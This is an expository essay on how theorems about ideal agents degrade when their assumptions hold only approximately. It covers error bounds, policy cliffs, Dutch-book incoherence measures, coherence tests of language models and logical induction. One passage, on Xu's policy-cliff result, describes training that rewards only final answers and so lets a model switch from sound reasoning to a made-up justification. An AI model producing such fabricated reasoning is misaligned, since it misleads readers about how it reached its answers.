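# How theorems about ideal agents hold up when their assumptions are only approximately true

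## What an approximate version of a theorem is

Decision theory, game theory and the theoretical study of artificial intelligence contain many theorems about ideal agents. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The best-known of these theorems is probably the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that these preferences obey four axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences never run in a circle; mixing the same third lottery into both lotteries in a comparison never reverses the comparison; and no outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If the axioms hold, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent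 always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

This theorem is exact, meaning that it applies only to agents that meet its conditions perfectly. An agent with even one circular preference fails those conditions, so nothing about that agent follows from the theorem.

No trained neural network exactly meets the conditions of these theorems. The conditions are equalities, or statements containing "always" or "never", and training does not satisfy them exactly. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 1, but a network that has learned from finite data, and whose training stopped before its errors reached zero, may well give 0.71 and 0.30. Rewording a question often changes the answer. Many systems also pick their output partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

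Nate Showell came close to calling the theorems irrelevant in a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a post defending mathematical research into what agency is. Showell argued that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems, which made it doubtful that the models were relevant at all. Altair replied that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current systems, but granted that there is not yet one to test.

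Throughout applied mathematics, people use theorems whose conditions don't hold exactly. No field has perfectly straight sides, but surveyors still use Euclid's theorems because a slightly crooked side causes only a slight error in the area. The forum post *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* makes this a general requirement that a theory's axioms should "fail gracefully". Its example is linear algebra, which is useful in practice because most of the things people want to optimise are smooth, and so roughly linear over small ranges. Some theorems about agents fail gracefully and others don't, so each has to be checked mathematically.

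Thomas Kwa asked on a forum for AI alignment research whether there are approximate versions of "selection theorems", which are theorems about the kind of agent that evolution, training or competition tends to produce. Kwa had not seen anyone discuss such versions, thought they might be easy to prove, and hoped for results that would fit real humans, companies, animals and machine-learning systems. The closest thing Kwa knew of to an approximate version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was the logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer.

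Approximate versions matter for arguments about advanced AI. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* describes, and opposes, one common argument. Its first step is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow strategies that some other available strategy beats, for instance by accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (a Dutch book). Its second step is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow such strategies. The conclusion is that such AI will maximise expected utility. Even someone who accepts the first step should hesitate at the second, since the most one can expect of a real system is that it will rarely follow beaten strategies, or will follow only those that are slightly worse than an alternative. The exact theorem does not establish what follows from this weaker premise.

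### Error bounds

An approximate version of a theorem is a result about what follows when an agent violates the theorem's conditions by at most some stated amount, usually written ε (epsilon). The amount may be a probability in one theorem and a sum of money in another. Stating the units matters because people call many things approximately rational, and without a measure of distance we can't tell whether such a claim is false. A commenter on the post *Embedded Agency* objects that its use of "approximates" is "so loose as to be deeply misleading", and compares it with calling the work of a single neuron approximate Bayesian reasoning. Given a measure of distance, we can call a trained system near-rational if its measured behaviour violates some exact condition of rationality by a small amount.

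An error bound is a formula that takes the size of the violation, ε, and gives a limit on how wrong the conclusion can be. A theorem has smooth degradation if the error in its conclusion shrinks to zero at a known rate as ε does. Abrupt failure means that the conclusion is off by some fixed amount however small ε is.

The Kelly criterion, one of Kwa's own examples, degrades smoothly. It is a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% each time. Kwa wanted to know how fast a bettor who departs from the rule by ε falls behind. For even-money bets with a chance p of winning, calculus gives a shortfall in the growth rate of about ε²/(8p(1−p)) per bet when ε is small. Staking 25% instead of 20% lowers the growth rate by about 0.13 percentage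 points per bet, and halving the departure cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The shortfall still adds up for someone who bets often. After a thousand bets, the Kelly bettor will typically have nearly four times as much money as the one who stakes 25%.

### Two actions

Smooth degradation and abrupt failure can occur in the same problem. Suppose action A is worth 1.00 and action B is worth 0.99. A perfect agent takes A. An agent that values B correctly but underestimates A by 0.02 puts A at 0.98 and takes B, so its choice switches to a different action while the value it gets falls by only 0.01.

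The agent gets a value of 0.99 when it could have had 1.00, a loss half as large as the mistake. The loss is small, but the agent's choice is different, so an observer who used the exact theorem to predict A would be wrong every time.

If every estimate of an action's value is within ε of the truth, the action the agent picks is worth at most 2ε less than the best action, no matter how many actions there are. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best action's. The best action's estimate is at most ε below its true value, and the chosen action's true value is at most ε below its estimate, so these two errors add up to at most 2ε.

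No such bound exists for the choice. With a gap of 0.01 between A and B, errors smaller than 0.005 in each estimate cannot reverse the decision, but the tolerable error shrinks with the gap. If two actions differ by 0.0001, the agent's estimates must be a hundred times more accurate, and if the actions tie exactly, any error can decide between them. For any ε above zero, there is a decision that errors of size ε can reverse, so the choice can change abruptly even where the value changes continuously.

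The same holds for agents that make many decisions in a row, but stating it requires two more terms. The horizon is the number of decisions over which one adds up the results. A player with forty moves to make has a horizon of 40. When there is no last move, theorists usually use a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10.

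Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that a small change in rewards has a bounded effect on the values of actions but can have a large effect on which action the agent chooses. If rewards change by at most r at every step, then D, the largest resulting change in the value of any action under optimal play, is at most r for the present step plus γD for all later steps, where γ is the discount factor. So D ≤ r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, values move by at most a hundred times the change in reward, which is a large multiple, but the bound is still proportional to r. When several actions tie for best, however, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can make one of them the unique optimum. If the agent had been dividing its choices evenly among m tied actions, then however small the change in reward, it moves a share (m−1)/m of the agent's probability, which is half for two actions and nine tenths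 for ten. The choice is stable where the best action is unique and stays unique under all nearby rewards.

When two actions are worth nearly the same, which one the agent takes is unimportant only if the values include everything that matters. Xu applies the result to language models, for which an action is the next piece of text. If training rewards only a correct final answer, then sound reasoning and a made-up justification that reach the same answer earn the same reward, even though a reader would value them differently. A small change in the reward can then move the model from one to the other. Xu interprets several known failures of language models as jumps of this kind. That is plausible, but the theorem establishes only that such jumps are possible, not that they caused any given failure.

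Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus in training for spreading one's choices, makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward. In the two-action case, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ sets the amount of spread. With τ = 0.1, it takes A about 52.5% of the time before the misjudgement and about 47.5% after it. The misjudgement therefore causes a small shift instead of a complete switch, but the agent now takes the worse action almost half the time even when it judges perfectly.

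### Reading the choice off the result

The example also works in reverse, which is how people who test trained systems usually encounter it. Regret is the gap between an agent's result and the best achievable result, so scoring 97 points when 100 were possible is a regret of 3. An ε-optimiser is an agent that always makes a choice worth within ε of the best one available, so a 0.01-optimiser may take B every time.

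Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives the exact relation between regret and the probability of choosing the wrong action when two actions have different success rates. Regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, equals the probability of choosing wrongly times the gap between the two success rates, divided by the higher rate. If the success rates are 1.00 and 0.99, an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 1%. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with the same regret chooses wrongly about 1.1% of the time. We can therefore infer an agent's choices from its good performance only when the success rates differ substantially. Nayebi uses this relation to prove selection theorems for agents with low but non-zero regret, which partly answers Kwa.

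### What one may relax

"Nearly ideal" can mean several things. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) call perfect maximisation and perfect knowledge "probably unattainable in any complex environment" and then relax the conditions one at a time.

An agent may know everything there is to know and still take an action slightly worse than the best one, as an ε-optimiser does.

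The agent may also lack the certainty that the theorem assumes. Its model of the world may be slightly wrong, or it may be only 99% confident of something the theorem requires it to know. Theorems about games often require common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An approximate version can assume that the players only come close to this. Some other theorems concern agents that act on what they can prove, and an approximate version can let those agents act on what is very probable instead.

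The assumption of unlimited computation is the easiest to overlook. An ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it knows the factors of a thousand-digit number as soon as it reads the number. Relaxing this assumption means limiting the steps an agent may take or the length of the proofs it may search. Ghani (2025) writes in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* that one reason for having approximate theories is that exact answers may be too difficult, or even impossible, to compute.

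In practice these shortcomings occur together, and limited computation shows up as bad choices. Distinguishing them is still useful because errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Tětek and colleagues study agents that can rewrite themselves. If such an agent has slightly wrong knowledge, the worst-case loss does not grow over time, since the agent still refuses any change that looks bad given its nearly correct knowledge. If it instead makes slightly suboptimal choices, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially.

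### Questions to ask of an approximate version

The violation of an assumption can be measured in the worst case or on average. Tětek and colleagues use the worst case because they want guarantees for powerful systems, though they grant that not every agent covered by their bounds would do as badly as the bounds allow. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over a family of test goals, which is far easier to check but allows much worse failures on individual goals. For example, an agent with an average regret of 1% over a thousand tasks could fail completely on ten of them, and its average regret would rise if those ten became more common. Most measurements of trained systems are averages, even though the worry about a powerful system is often a single bad case.

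The distinction also shows how much remains to be proved. *How theory can help AI safety* describes an AI built roughly as a utility maximiser, with a utility function that captures human values imperfectly, and raises the question of how the value of the future is then distributed. It reports that no theorem answers this question. Tětek and colleagues do have a bound for agents with a slightly wrong utility function, but it requires the function to be within ε of the right one in every situation, so it doesn't cover the troubling case of a function that is nearly right in most situations and badly wrong in a few.

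The constants in a bound may grow with the horizon or with the number of options. That same bound is 2ε/(1−γ), which is the 2ε of the two-action example summed over a discounted future. It comes to 20ε for γ = 0.9 and 2,000ε for γ = 0.999. But the most an agent can earn in that model, where each step is worth between 0 and 1, is 1/(1−γ), so the loss is never more than a fraction 2ε of the maximum. Other bounds grow faster than the maximum and eventually exceed it, at which point they rule nothing out.

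When errors are random, the largest overestimate tends to grow slowly with the number of options. Suppose an agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest overestimate will average about 0.015 among ten options, 0.032 among a thousand, and 0.049 among a million. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimated one, so this growth will matter if the agent searches through enough options.

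*Is there a known rate, or only convergence in the limit?* Nayebi's bound on the error in reconstructing an agent's picture of its environment from its choices has a rate. One term shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of repeated trials in a test goal, so making that term ten times smaller requires goals with a hundred times as many trials. Another term is proportional to the average regret, and increasing n does not remove it. A theorem that shows only that the error tends to zero is much weaker, because the error could still stay at one half for the first trillion steps. The main guarantees for logical inductors are of this kind. Applying such a result to a system that stopped training after a finite number of steps would first require finding a rate.

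## Incoherent probabilities and guaranteed betting losses

Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem about betting has an approximate version with a known rate and no unknown constants. The theorem concerns an agent that states a probability for each of several events and will trade at the prices those probabilities imply. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.71, it will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if it rains for $0.71. A bettor chooses which tickets to buy from the agent or sell to it, and how many of each. De Finetti proved that the bettor can find trades that guarantee a profit (a Dutch book) exactly when the agent's probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution gives those numbers to those events.

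The network gives a probability of 0.71 to rain and 0.30 to no rain. A bettor sells it one ticket on each for a total of $1.01. One ticket will pay $1 and the other nothing, so the network loses a cent whether or not it rains.

The theorem classifies agents only as coherent or incoherent. A network that gives probability 0.9 to rain and 0.9 to no rain is incoherent, just like the first network, although it would lose eighty times as much on the same two tickets.

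### The sure loss as a distance

To compare the two networks we have to limit the bets, so suppose the face values of all the tickets in the book, bought or sold, add up to at most $1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that the largest profit the bettor can then guarantee equals the agent's incoherence, ε. This is the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest difference in any single entry. For 0.71 and 0.30 the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.705 and 0.295, so ε is 0.005. The bettor does best by selling the agent half a ticket on each event, which guarantees a profit of half a cent.

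The bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than ε. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let q be a coherent set of probabilities that differs from p by at most ε in every entry. If q gave the true probabilities, the bettor's average profit would be the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). This sum is at most ε because the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1, and a profit that the bettor collects in every outcome can't exceed the average.

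The proof that the bettor can always reach ε uses linear-programming duality, the principle that a maximisation problem with linear constraints has a matching minimisation problem with the same answer. Here the bettor plays against an opponent who picks probabilities for the outcomes to minimise the bettor's average profit. By duality, the result is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first and picks q, the bettor does best by putting the whole dollar on the event where q and p differ most, which earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore picks the q whose largest difference from p is as small as possible. That smallest value is ε, so some book must guarantee ε when the bettor moves first.

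In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, a language model answered questions about a stock's return on the next day, in units of its usual daily variation. It gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events from the model for a total of $0.2611 and sell it a third of a ticket on the third for $0.2722. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps $0.0111. The probabilities become consistent if the first two are raised by 0.0111 each and the third is lowered by 0.0111, the same amount as the bettor's profit in dollars.

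Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, graded incoherence by betting losses, dividing the sure loss by the money that one side or the other has to put up. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, connected distances from coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Finding the best Dutch book can be hard because the number of outcomes can double with each event added. The theory of logical induction deals with bettors whose computation is limited.

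### Why the cap matters

One could object that the size of a sure loss is meaningless because it depends on the size of the bets. The bettor who won $0.0111 could have won over $11,000 by making the same bets a million times larger, and could make any incoherent agent lose that much, however slight its incoherence. If so, a sure loss shows only that an agent is incoherent, not how incoherent it is.

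De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, accept that losses can grow without limit as the stakes grow, so they cap the stakes before measuring losses. The loss per dollar staked stays the same when the bets grow, just as an interest rate stays the same when the loan grows. Two lenders can charge different rates, such as 1% and 20%, even though both could collect any sum in interest from a large enough loan.

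A different cap on the bets gives a different distance. De Bona and Staffel allow up to $1 on each bet instead of $1 in total. The largest sure loss then equals the total adjustment needed to reach coherence, a result they credit to De Bona and Finger. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.71 to rain and 0.30 to no rain in each of a thousand cities. With $1 in total, the largest sure loss is half a cent, the same as for one city. With $1 per bet, it is $10, because the loss then depends on how many inconsistencies there are and not only on the worst one a bettor can find.

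The ranking of agents by incoherence can even depend on how we measure the loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, consider three events of which exactly one will happen. One bookmaker gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5, and both bookmakers face the same sure loss, which is one sixth of a dollar under the first cap on stakes and half a dollar under the second. But if we divide the gambler's profit by the money the gambler has to put up, the rates are 1/3 against the first bookmaker and 3/7 against the second, because the gambler does better against the second by ignoring the third event.

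A claim that one set of probabilities is more coherent than another must therefore specify which cap is used. The degradation is smooth under either cap. With n events, the sum of the adjustments is at least as large as the largest adjustment and at most n times as large, so for a fixed set of events both losses shrink to zero together.

### Beliefs that change over time

An agent whose probabilities are coherent at each moment can still be guaranteed to lose money if it bets both before and after an update. David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much money is at stake. They call a model coherent over an update if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Exact Bayesian updating guarantees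 this, but most machine-learning models don't update that way.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6. It also assigns equal chances to this probability being 0.8 or 0.6 after the next barometer reading. Its expected future probability of rain is therefore 0.7, so its probability of no rain is 0.4 now and 0.3 on average after the reading. A bookmaker with a stake of α dollars makes three trades.

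1. The bookmaker sells the model a contract that pays α if it stays dry, for 0.4α.
2. The bookmaker buys from the model, for 0.3α, a promise to pay α times whatever probability the model gives to no rain after the reading.
3. After the reading, the bookmaker buys from the model a contract that pays α if it stays dry, at the model's new price. The promise pays for this exactly.

The two contracts on dry weather cancel, and the model has lost 0.1α.

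Here too the bets need a limit. Reason and colleagues require that the model's wealth always cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. If the model starts with $1, then 1 − 0.1α must be at least α, so α can be at most 1/1.1 and the loss is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9% of the model's wealth. In general, the largest sure loss is D/(1+D) of initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected future prediction, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. No set of trades can exceed this, because a sure loss L is at most D times the spread between the best and worst net payoffs of the contracts traded before the update, and the wealth requirement limits that spread to at most 1 − L. Therefore L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1+D). This bound is close to D when D is small, and it never exceeds one half.

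Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for updating, is undefined for an agent whose probabilities are incoherent. De Bona and Staffel propose that such an agent should not plan to update in a way that increases its sure loss. In their example, Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to not-B. With at most $1 on each bet, a bettor can be sure of winning $0.10 from either of them. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Both will then be coherent, but Jane's plan seems to fit their earlier probabilities better.

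The guaranteed losses confirm this. The bettor sells Clara a ticket on "A and B" for $0.40 and a ticket that pays $0.30 if B is false for $0.03. If B is true, the bettor then buys a ticket on A from her for $0.30. She loses $0.13 in every case. Jane's plan does not increase her guaranteed loss of $0.10, because the coherent probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.9 and 0.1 are within a distance of 0.10 from hers and agree exactly with her plan.

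Schervish and colleagues had found something similar in their 1999 paper. Suppose a bookmaker gives three exclusive events, one of which must happen, the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.9. The bookmaker must then state a probability for the second event given that the first doesn't happen. Any value between about 0.29 and 0.43 leaves the gambler's rate of profit unchanged. Bayes' formula gives 0.2/(0.2+0.4), or about 0.33, which is within this range. Whenever the bookmaker's probabilities add up to less than 1, and so are incoherent, using Bayes' formula leaves the gambler's rate of profit unchanged.

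Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that Bayesian updating can turn the more coherent of two agents into the less coherent one, depending on luck. Suppose two agents hold beliefs about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Agent A spreads its belief over the values of θ in proportion to 1/(1−θ), which adds up to infinity. Agent B uses 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which adds up to π. A coherent agent's beliefs add up to 1, so B is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once, and each agent multiplies its belief in each value of θ by the probability of the result given that value. B's total becomes π/2 whichever way the coin lands. A's total stays infinite after tails but becomes 1 after heads, so if the coin happens to land heads, A becomes coherent and B is now the less coherent agent, although it updated correctly.

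B's own total gets closer to 1 either way, so only its rank gets worse. The same procedure can also make an agent more incoherent by moving its total further from 1. If an agent spreads its belief evenly over θ with a total of 0.8, heads will lower the total to 0.4. But this happens to coherent agents too. An even spread with a total of 1 falls to 0.5 after heads, because Babic leaves out the last step of ordinary Bayesian updating, which rescales the result to add up to 1.

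Babic deliberately leaves out the rescaling step because it would remove all the incoherence in this example except where the total is infinite, leaving no degrees of incoherence to compare. That is a fair objection to ranking agents by their incoherence after an update, but a much weaker objection to reducing incoherence. De Bona and Staffel, whose rule leads to coherent probabilities after the update, see removing the incoherence as a benefit. Babic directs the objection only at the claim that coherence improves accuracy, and finds the argument from betting losses "compelling".

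### What incoherence costs

Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes Staffel's case for approximate coherence, which is that an incoherent agent can always nudge its probabilities towards coherence in a way that reduces its betting losses and is certain to make it more accurate. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change. The network with 0.71 and 0.30 illustrates the gain in accuracy. If we measure its inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), it scores 0.17410 if it rains and 0.99410 if it stays dry. Moving to 0.705 and 0.295 lowers both scores by 0.00005.

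The guaranteed gain in accuracy is small. It equals 2ε², while the betting loss is ε, so making the incoherence ten times smaller makes the betting loss ten times smaller and the guaranteed gain a hundred times smaller. Not every move towards coherence improves accuracy. Probabilities of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain are coherent, but they are much less accurate than the original probabilities if it rains.

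In extreme cases, an agent can have either coherence or accuracy without the other. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the opposite case. An event happens half the time, and a predictor always correctly assigns it a probability of 0 or 1 but always assigns its negation 0.5. These probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the predictor is calibrated on both questions, but its two probabilities always add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

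Reason and colleagues tested how incoherence affects decisions other than bets, using models that choose which data to collect next. A standard method scores each candidate by how much the model expects to learn from it. There are several formulas for this score, and they all agree when the model is coherent. When it is incoherent, the formula that subtracts expected future uncertainty from current uncertainty has an error proportional to the incoherence. A second formula, which averages how far each possible update would move the prediction, has an error proportional to the square of the incoherence. Both errors grow smoothly with incoherence, but the model's choice can still flip, as it did between actions A and B.

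Reason and colleagues ran eight approximate models in 1,000 simulated environments and compared each formula with a reference version that uses the expected future prediction throughout. The subtraction formula picked different data from the reference version on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, while the averaging formula did so on only 1% to 20%. In a separate experiment with a simple regression model, the subtraction formula chose worse data than random selection did. With the reference version, the same model performed almost as well as exact Bayesian updating.

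The loss from a changed choice depended on how accurate the model's predictions were, not on how incoherent the model was. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but a changed choice increased predictive error by 0.030 nats in one and 0.0035 nats in the other. Measuring incoherence therefore shows how easily a model's decisions can be distorted, but you have to test its predictions against data to learn how much harm that does.

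### Sure losses in language models

Andrews and Sarkar measured ε in 15 language models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several models with open weights. They drew 100 stock-days (a stock on a date) from August to December 2025 and showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that combine one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user. Calculating ε requires only the model's answers and the logical relations between the events, so it can be done before the outcomes are known.

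The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average sure loss of 0.0021 per dollar staked, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had 0.199, about a hundred times as much. For an event and its complement, a sure loss of 0.0021 means that the two probabilities add up to about 1.004 or 0.996, and a sure loss of 0.199 means they add up to about 1.4 or 0.6. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the sure loss. GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

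Accuracy varied much less, with the forecasts' average squared error ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A more capable model may be better at both, so this doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Reason and colleagues found no such agreement among models for tabular data. TabPFN, a network trained in advance on artificial datasets, was the most accurate on seven of eight datasets, but it was far less coherent over updates than a cruder method on every classification task.

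Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely connected. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about combinations of two stocks' returns, as well as about each stock alone, more than doubled the average sure loss, raising it by 0.0024. Part of this increase was bound to happen, since adding events can never reduce ε. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, and the sets with tighter logical links still had a higher sure loss, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. A system that relies on thousands of connected beliefs could thus be considerably less coherent than a test on 14 events suggests, and errors can accumulate over long chains of inference.

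Irrelevant remarks also increased the sure loss, in some cases tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said that their gut feeling was 70% or that they felt really optimistic. Even mentioning coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70% had a measurable effect. If a stray number shifts every answer towards it, it will raise the probabilities of an event and its complement together, which would explain some of this. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but other useful information (the company's name, a news headline or a prescribed forecasting procedure) made them less coherent.

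Random variation explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the five helped only modestly. But asking all 14 questions at once reduced the sure loss to about the level of rounding error, so the model can evidently produce coherent probabilities when it sees the related events together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) likewise found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code.

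These results come from one kind of forecast, and the experiments with wording used one model. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. That corresponds to a sure loss of 0.032, about fifteen times GPT-OSS-120B's.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the sure loss as a training signal, since one can compute it exactly without knowing how events turned out. But a model could get a perfect score by being certain of one arbitrary outcome, so training would also need to reward accuracy.

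## Logical induction and bettors with limited computation

Andrews and Sarkar could calculate a language model's exact sure loss because their 14 events depended on only four possible outcomes. A hundred yes-or-no claims can have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) shows that deciding whether the probabilities given to a list of logical claims are consistent with one another is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would also solve thousands of others for which nobody has found a fast method, so there probably isn't one. The problem is hard even when every claim has probability 1, because the probabilities are then consistent only if all the claims can be true together, and deciding that is already NP-complete.

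A coherent agent must be certain of every theorem of arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms, so the agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that gives it a probability of 10% because it hasn't done the calculation is incoherent, and a bettor who has done the calculation is sure to profit. No computer program can avoid every such loss, because it would have to give probability 1 to every provable sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one, and logicians have proved that no program can separate the two.

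### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps de Finetti's bets but limits the bettor's computation. Each day the agent publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover slowly extends a list of proved sentences. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

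A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the agent's prices. Its computing time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the sentences proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the agent if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit as the days pass. An agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

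For example, suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. After that its profit grows by $0.50 a day without limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose the prover shows only that at least one of A and B is true. A trader who has bought ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

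De Finetti's condition forbids any guaranteed loss to any bettor. A logical inductor only has to withstand bettors who compute quickly, and it may lose money even to them as long as each one's total winnings stay bounded. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day, so we could replace a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first trillion days and it would still be a logical inductor.

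### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any trade that could make the trader lose more than its budget.
3. It adds all these trades together into one combined trade, multiplying those of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b).
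4. It searches for prices at which the combined trade can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suitable prices always exist because the trades are continuous. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trade would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trade buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one candidate after another.

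The combined trade can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. For any one trader, the budgets limit the weighted losses of all the others to $2 in total. Each trader's weighted gain is therefore below $3, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Since this limit is finite for every trader, no trader exploits the agent.

The inequality is also an explicit error bound that holds from the first day, but the bound doubles with each place down the list. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $1, the upper bound on winnings is about $7.6 × 10³⁰.

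### What the criterion guarantees, and when

If a polynomial-time program can detect a flaw in the prices and keep profiting from it, the flaw must eventually disappear. Each price converges, for instance, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if it kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60. The limiting prices are coherent, because a trader could profit every day from an inconsistency that never went away.

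Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can give sentences reasonable prices before it has proofs of them. Without this, coherence in the limit would be of little use. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running it on input n may take far longer than n days, but the sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and its price on day n tends to $1 as n grows. Similarly, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to $0.10.

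These results don't establish how soon the prices become good, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute this in general. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that has no proof. For some ε, the price will then fail to stay above 1 − ε after the computed day. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the supposed program can't exist.

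This result rules out a single computable rate for all sentences, but narrower classes of sentences might still have one. The algorithm's running time has no useful estimate either, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal". It depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which they do not specify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

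### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities. An agent could use them to choose the action with the highest expected utility, but no outcome would ever show whether its estimates for the actions it never takes were right. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore defines rationality using only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

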